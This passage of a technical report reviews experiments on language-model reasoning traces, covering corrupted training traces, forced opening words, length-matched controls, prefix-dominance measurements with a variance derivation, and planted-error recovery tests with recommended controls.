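| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the written-up solution | 49.5 |
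| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

The paper's subtitle sums this up as "Structure, not content, is what matters!" Structure here means the logical order of the steps, not their layout. The results give no reason to think that a trace only has to look like reasoning. Training on steps from other problems left the model worse than before, even though each step looked right on its own and came from a correct trace. The subtitle's claim about content is also too strong, since accuracy collapsed when every digit was random. A model can apparently learn from traces with many errors as long as enough correct material remains.

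Differences of 3 or 4 points in the table can arise by chance, since removing 20% of the "wait" sentences gave 62.3% and removing 50% gave 65.9%. The wrong-answer traces and the traces without "wait" both gave results within about 3 or 4 points of the correct traces.

A model trained on shuffled steps began more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. It had learned to write the phrases of self-correction without actually correcting itself, and it scored no better than before training.

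### Changing only the first word

Reasoning models tend to start their traces in the same few ways. *Mid-Think* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and Qwen3 models commonly begin with "Okay" or "Alright", and that developers train new models on such traces, so the new models learn the same openings.

In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) forced three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, to start their responses with different words or phrases. They tested the models on problems from GSM8K, MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Changing the opening changed accuracy by up to 20% and response length by a factor of up to 5.8. "Okay" and "Alright" led to longer traces with more checking and to better results in mathematics.

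For example, when asked for 66 + 50 in base 7, the 8-billion-parameter model began with "First", worked out the digits 6 and 4 and a carried 1, and then answered 116. When the researchers made it begin with "Okay", it did the sum in two ways and got the correct answer, 146. But starting with "Okay" can also lead to a wrong answer. When asked for the capital of Greece, the smallest model answered Athens after starting with "The", but after "Okay" it went back and forth for nine paragraphs and answered Thessaloniki.

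Larger sets of such questions showed the same pattern. Forcing the trace to open with "Okay" raised accuracy on arithmetic in unusual bases by up to 60%, while short, direct openings worked better for questions about capitals. When no opening was forced, the models mostly produced the less helpful form, with direct traces for the arithmetic and long ones for the capitals.

Nguyen and colleagues explain this with what they call a fork in the road, a point in a training text where several continuations would be reasonable and nothing earlier explains why the writer chose one. The distilled models had learned from two kinds of text, direct solutions by DeepSeek-V3 and long traces by DeepSeek-R1 that double back and check. No example gave the reason for its style. A model trained on this mixture has to pick a style with its first word, using only the cues that happened to go with each style in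 training. On this account, "Okay" selects the style of the rest of the response but adds nothing to the reasoning itself.

Repeating the test requires forcing the opening words, because natural traces can mislead. If a model starts with "Okay" mainly when a question is hard, the word will be associated with long traces even if it has no effect. *Beyond the Opening* (2026), which studies the same three models, therefore uses both natural and forced openings. It tests "Okay", "Alright", "First" and "To", which together account for most of the models' natural first words. A word that a model never starts with could lower accuracy just by being unfamiliar. If the token limit is too low, it cuts off long traces before they reach an answer, which makes "Okay" look worse than it is. Nguyen and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens.

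### Replacing the trace with text of the same length

The first word of a trace can change how a model reasons, but most of the trace's benefit might come from its content. The benefit might instead come from the trace's length, which gives the model more tokens to process before it answers, or from its style, since text that reads like careful reasoning might by itself make a right answer more likely.

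To separate these explanations, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, took traces from five open models, three from the Qwen3 family and two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family. The questions were GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions from 14 subject areas with up to ten options each. The procedure has four steps:

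1. Have the model write a full trace for a question.
2. Replace the trace with a control text that has the same number of tokens.
3. End the reasoning there, so that the next token has to be the answer.
4. Read off the probability of each answer letter and count the likeliest one as the model's answer.

The baseline is each model's accuracy with an empty trace, which was between 30.8% and 50.4%. The table gives the range of changes from that baseline across the five models and two benchmarks.

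| Text in place of the trace | What it shares with the real trace | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The real trace | Everything | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Random tokens | Length | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace for another question | Length and style | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| The same tokens in random order | Length and vocabulary | +0.3 to +10.8 |

Random tokens placed before the answer made almost no difference, so the gain does not come from length alone.

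Giving a model a trace from another question tests whether the style of reasoning helps, because the trace has the usual phrases, equations and self-corrections but concerns something else. No model gained more than 3 points from such a trace, and all five lost accuracy on MMLU-Pro, so reasoning-like text alone is not enough to raise accuracy much. The losses do not show that the style is harmful, because the trace supports an answer to a different question, which can push the model towards a wrong letter. A trace in the same style that favoured no option would measure the effect of style more cleanly.

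Shuffling a trace's tokens tests whether the words help without their order. In seven of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, the shuffled trace kept between about a quarter and a third of the gain from the real trace. This remaining gain probably comes from surviving content rather than form. If the right option appears repeatedly in a trace, it appears just as often after shuffling.

The real trace beat every control for every model on both benchmarks, by at least 13 points. Most of the gain in this experiment therefore comes from content that is relevant to the question and in a sensible order. This agrees with the training results of Li and colleagues, where individually sensible steps did not help when they were in the wrong order or came from the wrong problem.

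### When formatting tips the answer

In the same study, formatting does seem to have changed one model's answers. Mathematical texts often put the final result in a box, which the typesetting language LaTeX writes as `\boxed{}`. Qwen3-8B used this formatting in 27% of its traces, although the instructions asked for a single letter. On MMLU-Pro, it chose option A in 68.3% of the boxed cases and 11.4% of the others, and its accuracy was 33.6% against 71.6%. On GPQA Diamond, it chose A in 82.2% of the boxed cases and 16.5% of the others, with an accuracy of 44.2% against 50.8%. Ballon and colleagues noticed the problem because this model's accuracy, unlike that of the other four, fell over the last tenth of the trace.

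The boxed cases may have been harder questions, which would explain a lower score but not a preference for A, unless A was correct unusually often in those cases. Some of the effect probably arises because the researchers looked at the probabilities for a single token and compared only the plain letters. Qwen3-8B put about 25% of its probability on tokens other than answer letters, close to the share of boxed traces. So in the boxed cases the model was probably about to write `\boxed{` followed by its answer, and the researchers recorded the most probable plain letter instead. If the model had been able to finish the box, it might have given a different answer.

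Anyone who extracts answers from a single token can run into the same problem. A tester can check for it by adding up the probability of every token that isn't a valid answer, and letting the model write its full answer if that sum is large. The tester can also detect a bias toward certain letters by comparing how often the model chooses each letter with how often that letter is correct.

### Whether form acts through the opening

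The first-word experiment and the length-matched controls measure different things, so they can differ on how much form matters without conflicting. Ballon and colleagues made the model answer immediately after the control text, so a change of form could affect only the answer. Nguyen and colleagues let the model continue, so one word could change everything written after it. Form can select a mode of reasoning even if most of the benefit then comes from what the model writes in that mode.

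This suggests a link between the two faults in this report. A surface feature of the question might lead a model to start its trace in a particular way, and that opening might then determine whether the model reaches the right answer. If so, much of the harm from a problem's wording would occur in the first few lines of the trace.

Nguyen and colleagues found good evidence for this in a small artificial task, a version of the path-star problem with equations in place of arrows. The model gets a list such as n = 10, m = n + 12, l = n + 19 and has to calculate a variable at the end of one of two branches. Models trained on correct solutions chose a branch with high confidence whether it was right or wrong, and reordering the equations could make them switch. So a surface feature could determine how a solution opened, and therefore whether the answer was right. When the training solutions included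 a sentence explaining the choice of branch, a half-billion-parameter model reached 93% pass@1, and at least one of 32 attempts was right on virtually every problem.

For ordinary problems, the evidence supports only parts of the hypothesis that a question's form picks the opening and the opening fixes the outcome. In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues trained small models on GSM8K solutions, half in plain language and half in Python code, with only one kind for each problem. The mixture gave no reason to prefer code for any particular question, yet the models became increasingly certain about which kind to use for each new one. Something in the question apparently determined the choice, though the experiment does not identify what. The experiments with forced first words show that an opening can change the result, and so does the prefix dominance trap. But these experiments used different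 models and different kinds of opening, and none followed a change in a question's wording through the opening to the answer.

A tester could check whether a problem's wording affects accuracy through the opening of the trace by swapping openings. Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of problems in plain wording and 60% of the same problems in the style of a legal inventory. The tester takes the first sentence of each trace for the plain version and has the model continue from it under the inventory version. If accuracy returns to about 90%, the wording was acting through the opening. If it stays near 60%, the wording lowers accuracy later in the trace. In the first case, the reverse swap should lower accuracy on the plain version. The borrowed sentence must come before any calculation, or it would give away part of the solution.

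## Measuring how much the opening decides the outcome

Fixed-prefix tests compare a model's accuracy with and without a given opening. The size of the drop has an exact meaning, which differs slightly from how papers on the prefix dominance trap usually interpret it.

### Starting again from a wrong response

In *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models*, Luo and colleagues tested two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and QwQ-32B. For each model they took these steps:

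1. Generate 32 responses to each of the 30 questions in AIME 2024.
2. Pick ten questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and take one wrong response to each at random.
3. Keep the first 15% of the tokens of each wrong response as a prefix.
4. Have the same model write 16 continuations of each prefix, which gives 160 answers.
5. Compare their pass@1 with the model's pass@1 on the same questions when it starts from scratch.

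Scores fell by nearly 20 points in all three models, and by 19.88 points in the 14-billion-parameter model. When the researchers used openings from correct responses, that model scored 74.4%, so about a quarter of its continuations still ended in a wrong answer. In a later test, the openings from wrong responses were twice as long, at 30% of the response, and the model scored 28.8%.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun, Half Done*, ran a similar experiment on AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond with models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They collected four right and four wrong responses to each question, kept the first 15% of each and generated eight continuations. Openings from wrong responses lowered accuracy by up to 27.5 points, for the 14-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, and openings from right responses raised it by up to 20.2 points. The paper calls this the beginning lock-in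 effect and reports that it appears once the prefix reaches 15% of the trace and is largely in place by 35%.

### Forcing an answer after the first step

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, looked for the same dependence in traces that the model had written without interference. They sampled 64 traces for each of 60 questions from AIME 2024 and 2025. They counted everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, because that word often marks a change of approach. They ended the reasoning there, made the model answer, and checked whether this early answer was right. Removing the questions that a model always or never solved left 38 for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 37 for Qwen3-8B.

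For the distilled model, final accuracy was 40% lower when the early answer was wrong. The paper uses the percent sign for percentage points elsewhere, so this probably means 40 points. The gap was 43 on questions the model solved up to a third of the time, and 33 on those it solved more than two-thirds of the time. Across all questions, the correlation between a right early answer and a right final answer was r = 0.60. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern.

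The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because differences in difficulty between questions can produce one that large. Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard one many times each. Its early and final answers are each right 90% of the time on the easy question and 10% of the time on the hard one, and within each question the two are independent. Pooling equal numbers of traces from both questions still gives a correlation of 0.64.

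The gaps within each difficulty group are more convincing. Among questions with a success rate of at most 33%, differences in difficulty alone could produce a gap of at most 33 points between the two sets of traces. The actual gap is 43 points, so the early answer also predicts the outcome among traces for the same question.

However, a wrong early answer may come from a first step that is sound but unfinished, because the model has to guess when it is made to stop. Using "Alternatively" as a marker is also a problem because, as Liao and colleagues note, the word can appear late or not at all. If it appears near the end, the "first step" is most of the trace, so its answer will usually match the final one.

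They also used embeddings to compare the text of each step with the final conclusion, and found that the first step was the most similar. They take this as a sign that the first step sets the direction of the reasoning. But the first step and the conclusion both tend to restate the question, which would make them similar even if the first step had no influence.

### Prefix value

Both kinds of test concern the prefix value, V(b), which is the probability that a model reaches the right answer when it continues from prefix b. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) call this probability the "continuation value" in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They estimate it by generating several continuations and calculating the share that end correctly, as Luo and Sun did.

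In the marble problem, for example, a model might have a 90% chance of answering 6 after writing "Tom has whatever Maya doesn't have", and a 30% chance after writing "Altogether means we add". The values of these openings are 0.9 and 0.3. An estimate from a handful of continuations is rough. With 16 continuations, the estimate for an opening whose true value is 0.4 has a standard deviation of 0.12.

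### What the drop measures

The derivation below is this report's own arithmetic, not a result from the papers. It shows that the drop from wrong-response openings measures how much the openings differ in value.

Suppose the model solves a question with probability $p$, and we cut every response to it after the same number of tokens. The resulting openings differ, and so do their values. The average value over all openings is $p$, because starting from scratch is the same as drawing an opening at random and continuing from it.

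Openings taken from wrong responses are not a random sample. An opening with value $V$ leads to a wrong answer with probability $1-V$, so weak openings turn up more often among the wrong responses. If $P(b)$ is the probability of opening $b$, its probability among wrong responses is

$$P(b \mid \text{wrong}) = \frac{P(b)\,(1-V(b))}{1-p}$$

Averaging the values with these weights gives the expected accuracy of the continuations:

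$$E[V \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{E[V(1-V)]}{1-p} = \frac{p - E[V^2]}{1-p}$$

The variance of the values is $\mathrm{Var}(V) = E[V^2] - p^2$, and substituting it in gives

$$E[V \mid \text{wrong}] = p - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{1-p}$$

The expected drop is therefore $\mathrm{Var}(V)/(1-p)$. For right responses, an opening's weight is proportional to $V$, and the same steps give an expected gain of $\mathrm{Var}(V)/p$.

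To see how large a drop is, compare it with the total variation in outcomes. Scores of 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one have variance $p(1-p)$, which splits into two parts. $\mathrm{Var}(V)$ is the part that comes from differences between openings, and the rest comes from whatever happens after the cut. The share of the variance that the openings have already settled is

$$\text{settled share} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{p(1-p)} = \frac{\text{drop}}{p} = \frac{\text{gain}}{1-p} = \text{drop} + \text{gain}$$

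If $p$ is 0.6 and the drop is 0.20, then $\mathrm{Var}(V)$ is 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.08, and the settled share is 0.20/0.6, or one third. The expected gain from the openings of right responses is 0.08/0.6, or about 0.13.

A small example confirms the formula. Suppose the model begins in one of two ways, each half the time, and these openings have values of 0.88 and 0.32. The average is 0.6.

| | Strong opening | Weak opening |
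|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Share of all responses | 50% | 50% |
| Share of wrong responses | 15% | 85% |
| Share of right responses | 73% | 27% |

Continuing from the openings of wrong responses gives an accuracy of 0.15 × 0.88 + 0.85 × 0.32 = 0.404, a drop of 0.196 from the baseline of 0.6. Continuing from the openings of right responses gives 0.731, a gain of 0.131. The formula gives the same changes with a variance of 0.28² = 0.0784, slightly less than 0.08.

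The 14-billion-parameter model in *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* is close to this example. Its drop was 0.199, and it scored 74.4% from right-response openings, near the example's 73%. But the free accuracy of 0.6 is an assumption, based loosely on the model's 64.5% over all of AIME 2024. The settled share would be 40% if free accuracy on the ten chosen questions were 0.5, and 28% if it were 0.7.

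With several questions, dividing the average drop by the average success rate gives a mean settled share that weights easier questions more heavily. Adding the average drop to the average gain gives a mean that weights every question equally, so it is worth measuring both the drop and the gain.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, measured this effect in a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used 131 questions from MATH-500, with one wrong and one right response to each, and sampled 32 continuations per prefix. The model scored 50.3% from scratch, 38.3% when continuing from the first 30% of a wrong response, and 70.3% when continuing from the first 30% of a right one. The wrong openings lowered accuracy by 12 points and the right ones raised it by 20, which gives a settled share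 of 32%.

For a single question solved half the time, the drop and the gain would be equal. In these results the gain is much larger. Perhaps the opening determines more of the outcome on hard questions than on easy ones, which would raise the average gain and lower the average drop. Cutting each response at a percentage of its own length, as Kim and colleagues did, may also distort the numbers.

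A tester can also estimate $\mathrm{Var}(V)$ directly, by sampling openings without regard to the outcome and estimating the value of each. The variance of the estimates will be too large, because each contains noise from its own continuations. In the example with two openings, eight continuations each would add 0.02 to a true variance of 0.08. With $K$ continuations per opening, the tester can correct for this by averaging $\hat V(1-\hat V)/(K-1)$ over the estimates $\hat V$ and subtracting the result from their variance.

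### What a drop does and does not show

Some drop appears unless a model is equally likely to succeed after every opening. That would be a poor way to reason, since a trace that makes early progress should have a better chance than one that doesn't. For a given success rate, the drop and the gain rise and fall together because both depend on the same variance. Training that makes a model less sensitive to bad openings will therefore usually make good openings less useful to it, as Kim and colleagues saw in the models they trained.

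The expected drop also never shrinks as the cut moves later. With a cut at zero tokens, every opening is empty and has value $p$, so there is no drop. At the end of the response, every value is 0 or 1, and a finished wrong response stays wrong, so the drop is $p$. Between these points, the drop can only rise or stay level because the value at any point is the average of the values it might have after the next token, so each token can add to the variance but not reduce it. A sequence with this averaging property is called a martingale. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same property to calculate how much accuracy an uncertainty estimate loses when generation stops early.

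In *ParaThinker*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model the first 100, 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 tokens of its own wrong responses to AIME 2024 and sampled 16 continuations each time. Accuracy fell as the prefix grew. They concluded that the model suffers from "Tunnel Vision", in which flawed early tokens lock it into a line of reasoning. But for any model that ever gets the question right, even one that corrects most of its mistakes, accuracy from wrong-response prefixes has to fall towards zero as the prefix approaches the full response. Only the speed of the fall can therefore distinguish one model from another.

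Sun and colleagues describe an effect that is in place by 35% of the trace, but by the same argument, that figure is better read as the point where one curve flattened than as the point where the outcome is fixed. Accuracy from wrong-response prefixes has to reach zero by the end, so if it levels off at 35% of the trace, it is either already close to zero or will fall again later. In the other studies, accuracy was still well above zero at 30% of the trace (28.8% for Luo's 14-billion-parameter model and 38.3% for Kim's smaller one), and Kim and colleagues report that it kept declining with longer prefixes.

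A drop also does not by itself show that the model failed to notice an error, because an opening can have a low value without containing a mistake. For instance, it may start a valid but laborious method in which the model often makes errors later. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes prefix dominance as a condition in which "initial mistakes rigidly constrain the model's attention mechanism". The fixed-prefix experiments select openings by the final answer alone, and measure neither mistakes nor attention.

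One of the traces that Luo and colleagues print is for a problem about rhombuses whose four corners lie on the hyperbola $x^2/20 - y^2/24 = 1$ and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The task is to find the greatest number that is less than $BD^2$, the square of one diagonal, for every such rhombus. The answer is 480. The trace's opening, which the paper labels as bad, sets up the right equations but misstates the task as finding the least upper bound of $BD^2$ instead of the greatest lower bound.

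The continuation then does look for the lower bound, so this misreading didn't persist. It answers 80 for a different reason, which is that it lets a variable run from 5/6 to infinity. The other two corners must also lie on the hyperbola, and this limits the variable to 6/5, where $BD^2$ would be 480. The opening had stated that requirement correctly. The decisive error in this trace came after the prefix, though one trace can't show how often this happens. To test whether models notice errors, a tester has to supply an opening with a known error.

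### How early is early?

"Dominance" should therefore mean that the opening settles a large part of the outcome, not just that a drop exists. A simple baseline for comparison is an even pace, at which the first 15% of a trace would settle 15% of the variance. There is no reason to expect reasoning to keep an even pace, but the comparison makes the claim concrete.

The results differ on this measure. If Luo's 14-billion-parameter model solved 60% of its ten questions from scratch, the first 15% of the trace accounted for about a third of the variance, roughly twice the even pace. If accuracy from scratch was near 64.5% in Sun's experiment, the largest drop, 27.5 points, means that the first 15% accounted for 43%. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the first 30% of the trace accounted for 32%, almost exactly the even pace. That experiment used a smaller model and easier questions, and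 either could explain the difference.

Subhnil and colleagues give a reason not to equate early influence with an early point of no return. They studied wrong traces by two Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems and looked for the step after which the estimated value never again rose above 0.1. Among traces that began above 0.1, this step usually came late. This is compatible with a strong early influence, because a trace can lose much of its chance of success at the start and the rest much later. The weak opening in the example above has a value of 0.32, about half the original 0.6, but a model that continues from it still succeeds in nearly a third of its attempts.

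### What breaks the formula

The formula assumes that the continuations come from the same process as the original responses, and that the place of the cut doesn't depend on what the response says later. Three common choices violate these assumptions:

- **Cutting at a percentage of each response's own length.** The place of the cut then depends on how the response ends. Longer traces are often less accurate, so the cut tends to come later in wrong responses. If right responses averaged 8,000 tokens and wrong ones 16,000, a 15% cut would come after 1,200 tokens in one group and 2,400 in the other. The wrong-response openings would then have had twice as much text in which to go astray. If no opening affected the model's chances, even this kind of cut would produce no drop, but it can change the size of a real one.
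- **Changing the temperature.** This setting controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. If the continuations run at a different temperature from the original responses, some of the change in accuracy may come from the setting.
- **Changing the token limit.** If the prefix counts towards the same total limit as before, the formula still holds. If each continuation gets a fresh allowance, it has more room than the original response had, which can hide part of the drop. With a smaller allowance, more continuations run out before they reach an answer, and the drop looks larger.

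The first two may affect Luo's result. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* describes the prefix in one place as 15% of each selected response and elsewhere as 15% of the average response length. The formula requires a fixed number of tokens, which only the second version gives. The continuations ran at temperature 1, while the paper's general evaluations used 0.6. If the free responses in this experiment also ran at 0.6, temperature could account for some of the 20 points. Wen and colleagues cut at fixed token counts, so their experiment avoids the problem with percentages.

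A control run can detect all three problems. The tester picks responses at random, whether right or wrong, cuts them in the same way and generates continuations with the same settings. If the assumptions hold, these continuations will be as accurate as responses written from scratch, apart from random variation. If they are less accurate, the procedure is lowering the score, and the tester should measure the drop from the control's score instead.

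### How much ten prefixes can show

Luo and colleagues generated 160 continuations per model from only ten prefixes. Continuations of the same prefix share its strengths and weaknesses, so the 160 answers carry much less information than 160 independent ones would.

The uncertainty can be roughly estimated from the example with two openings, where the values for wrong responses have a standard deviation of 0.20. Estimating each value from 16 continuations adds noise of about 0.11, and estimating the free accuracy on each question from 32 responses adds another 0.09. Together these give a standard deviation of about 0.25 per question, or 0.08 for the average of ten. The 95% interval is then about ±15 points, so an observed drop of 20 points would be consistent with a true drop of 5 to 35 points. The real questions also differ in difficulty, which could widen the interval.

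With a free accuracy of 0.6, those limits correspond to a settled share between 8% and 58%. The results for one model are good evidence that the drop exists, but they don't rule out an even pace of 15%. The average is more certain because all three models lost nearly 20 points. If the models' errors were independent, the interval would shrink to about 9 points on either side, for a settled share between roughly 18% and 48%. The errors are not fully independent, because all three sets of questions come from the same 30. The same calculation gives an uncertainty of about 4 points around the 12-point drop on Kim and colleagues' 131 questions.

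A tester with a fixed budget learns more by adding prefixes than by adding continuations per prefix. In the example, ten prefixes with 16 continuations each leave an uncertainty of about 14 points in the accuracy from wrong openings. Using 160 prefixes with one continuation each would cut that to about 8 points with the same total number of continuations. Most of these prefixes can come from existing responses, since 32 responses to each of ten questions would include about 128 wrong ones if the model failed 40% of the time. One continuation per prefix is enough to estimate the average drop on those questions, though not the value of any single opening. Estimating how the model would do on other questions also requires testing more than ten questions.

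## Testing whether a model recovers from an error it is given

A prefix from a failed response may contain no mistake, so to test recovery, the tester inserts a known error into the trace.

A planted error also makes a drop in accuracy easier to interpret. Some drop is almost unavoidable with prefixes from failed responses, but a model that always catches a planted error scores as well as it would without the error. The tester also knows which answer follows from the error and can count how many wrong answers match it.

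The disadvantage of planting an error is that the model might never have made it by itself. A model that rarely makes such errors can do badly after a planted one and still be reliable in ordinary use.

### Choosing and placing the error

Here are four texts that a tester could plant in a trace for the marble problem, where the right answer is 6:

| Planted text | Type of fault | Answer if the model builds on it |
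|---|---|---|
| Tom has the marbles that Maya doesn't have, so 15 − 9 = 5. | Slip in a sound method | 5 |
| "Altogether" means we add, so we need 15 + 9. | Wrong method | 24 |
| Tom has the marbles that Maya doesn't have, so 15 − 9 = 6. The answer is 7. | Wrong answer after right steps | 7 |
| The train covers 120 km in 2 hours, so its speed is | Text about another problem | No particular number |

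A good score on one kind of inserted error is weak evidence that a model will recover from the others. The model can recover from an arithmetic slip by redoing one subtraction, but to recover from a wrong method it has to give up its plan. When correct steps are followed by a wrong answer, it has to resolve the contradiction between them. Inserted text about another problem tests whether the model returns to the original question.

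The tester also has to choose the source of the error. A mistake from the model's own failed traces is realistic, but someone has to find it first. An error written by another model or a person is easier to produce, but the change of style can affect the continuation even when the inserted text is correct. The tester can measure that effect by inserting a correct step from the same source and using the resulting score as the baseline.

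Reasoning models write their reasoning trace between thinking tags and give the final answer after the closing tag. If a tester puts an error inside the tags, the model continues from it as if it were its own reasoning. Liao and colleagues warn that if the error is in the user's message instead, the model may treat it as a distractor or as part of the question. To test self-correction, the tester therefore needs to be able to insert text inside the tags.

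### Scoring the continuation

A model can reach the right answer without mentioning the planted error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sorts continuations by whether the model bypasses the error, explicitly corrects it, or propagates it. In one example, the planted step claims that the Golgi apparatus is the main site of energy production in a cell and that the answer is therefore B. The model bypasses this error if it goes on reasoning about mitochondria, and propagates it if it answers B. Bypassing and correcting both count as recovery, but only an explicit correction shows that the model identified the mistake.

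A model can propagate even an obvious error. Gemma-2-9B-IT received a step stating that A is left of B and B is left of C, so A must be right of C. It continued with the order C, A, B and chose the matching option.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often give the right final answer even though a planted error has corrupted the trace. A tester who scores only the answer will miss the corrupted trace. One variant in the study closes the thinking section right after the error, so the model must answer without further reasoning. Another adds the word "Wait" to encourage a check. Comparing these variants helps show whether recovery depends on the reasoning that follows the error.

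### One bad step in a sound trace

The most extensive test of this kind gives an encouraging result. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, started from correct traces by nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 competition mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, all of which every model had solved. The procedure has four steps:

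1. Cut the model's own trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length.
2. Change the last remaining step, for example by adding a wrong inference, inserting a false mathematical fact, or replacing the step with a paragraph from Wikipedia.
3. Have the same model write eight continuations.
4. Count the model as robust on that problem if at least five of the eight end in the right answer.

By this measure, the models were close to perfect in most cases. Larger models generally did better, and early changes did more harm than late ones.

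The test favours high scores, because every model had already solved every problem. Some of the planted errors may also be correct steps. In the paper's illustration, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. The "wrong continuation" equates 500 plus the original with 12 less than nine times the original, which is correct and leads straight to the answer, 64. Another language model was instructed to write these wrong steps, and the example shows that asking for an error doesn't guarantee one. A tester therefore has to check each planted step before using it.

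The study also shows why the test needs a control that changes the trace without adding an error. Accuracy fell when another model reworded the whole trace but kept its content. The rewording had removed phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and the resulting traces were shorter. After noise or a misleading step, the models expressed doubt more often and usually recovered. Some interventions lengthened the trace by more than 200%, so the token limit has to leave room for recovery.

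### A finished solution with the wrong result

Liao and colleagues found far less recovery when they altered the result of a complete solution. They took a correct final write-up by the model, deleted the boxed answer and nearby sentences that gave the answer away, and used the rest as the first step of a new trace. In a second version, they shifted every remaining mention of the answer by 1 or 10. They added "Alternatively" after each version and let the model continue.

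| Model | Accuracy with the right number | Accuracy with the shifted number |
|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

The printed example is a geometry problem that asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator of a length. The altered solution correctly finds the length, 100/13, and its only error is in the final sum, which it gives as 100 + 13 = 103.

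The two versions differ only in the stated result, so that result must have determined the outcome in at least 66% of the distilled model's attempts and 34% of Qwen3-8B's. This is strong evidence that a wrong number in the trace can override a sound derivation. It is weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that errors at the start of reasoning propagate, because the altered number is the last line of a finished solution and no later step uses it. The models may just have repeated a number that looked like the answer.

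The 94.8% baseline does not measure how well the model does by itself, because the unaltered version still contains the right result. The 66-point gap therefore combines the help from a right number with the harm from a wrong one. Testing a third version with the last calculation deleted would separate the two effects.

### When the model copies a stated answer

A line that states the final answer can distort tests in which researchers corrupt part of a solution to see which steps matter. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models finished solutions to GSM8K problems and corrupted the first, middle or last third by swapping operations and raising numbers by one. These solutions ended with a line such as "The answer is 24", and Garcia then repeated the test with only that line removed. The table also includes synthetic problems whose solutions never state the final answer.

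| Solutions and model | Intact | First third corrupted | Middle third corrupted | Last third corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K with answer line, Qwen2.5-3B | 97.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K without answer line, Qwen2.5-3B | 96.0% | 94.3% | 89.7% | 92.0% |
| Synthetic, no answer line, Phi-3-mini | 80.0% | 3.3% | 71.7% | 70.0% |

Late corruption lowered accuracy by 76 points with the answer line present, but by only 4 points with it removed. The smaller drop comes from 300 questions, of which the corruption turned 18 wrong and 6 right, so the true drop could be anywhere from about 1 to 7 points. Even at 7 points, most of the original effect would have come from the answer line.

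The early steps matter most in the synthetic problems because they assign the question's quantities to variables that the later steps use, so a wrong value there affects everything that follows. An early error inserted into a GSM8K solution leaves the later numbers correct, and the model can use them. A model's own early error would usually carry through to later numbers, so this part of the GSM8K test underestimates the harm of early mistakes.

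Garcia also combined right and wrong steps with right and wrong answer lines. Qwen2.5-3B scored 95% with wrong steps and a right answer line, but 40% with right steps and a wrong answer line. Qwen3-8B, a newer and larger model, scored 98.7% and 35.3%. The steps still mattered, since both models scored under 5% when the steps and the answer line were both wrong.

In a further test, Garcia gave models reasoning in which every step was correct but the final line stated a wrong answer, and counted how often they repeated that answer. The rate was 63% for Qwen2.5-3B, 73% for Qwen3-8B, 48% for Qwen3-14B, 30% for Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, and 1% for Qwen2.5-32B. Three models with about 7 billion parameters repeated it 98% to 100% of the time.

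The wording of the wrong line varied, which complicates the comparison across model sizes. Qwen2.5-7B followed the line 100% of the time when it was strongly worded and 59% of the time in the ordinary version. In the ordinary version, the rate still fell steeply with size, to 6% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 1% for the 32-billion-parameter one. The 32-billion-parameter model got 94% of the questions right despite the wrong line but only 30% when given no solution, so it must have been using the solution's steps.

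The position of the wrong answer matters too. When Garcia moved it to a "Context" heading before the question, Qwen2.5-7B followed it only 2% of the time. Text under a heading may also influence the model less than a conclusion does, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of distance from the end. But it shows that having a wrong answer in the prompt isn't enough to produce the effect.

Small models don't necessarily choose an answer first and justify it afterwards. When Garcia stopped Qwen2.5-3B after the first step of its own solutions, the model could give fewer than 4% of the correct answers it later reached. The copying appeared when the model read a completed solution.

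### Three controls for a planted error

Garcia recommends three checks before anyone draws conclusions from damaged reasoning:

- **A question-only control.** Run the model on the same questions without any supplied reasoning. If it does just as well, it may be ignoring the supplied steps, and its robustness to damage shows nothing about them. Qwen2.5-3B scored 6% without a solution and 97% with one, so it clearly used the text.
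- **A format check.** Record where the text states its final answer. Then remove the statement and repeat the test.
- **An all-position sweep.** Damage the beginning, middle and end separately. A test of one position can't show whether that position is special or whether any damage of the same kind would do as much harm.

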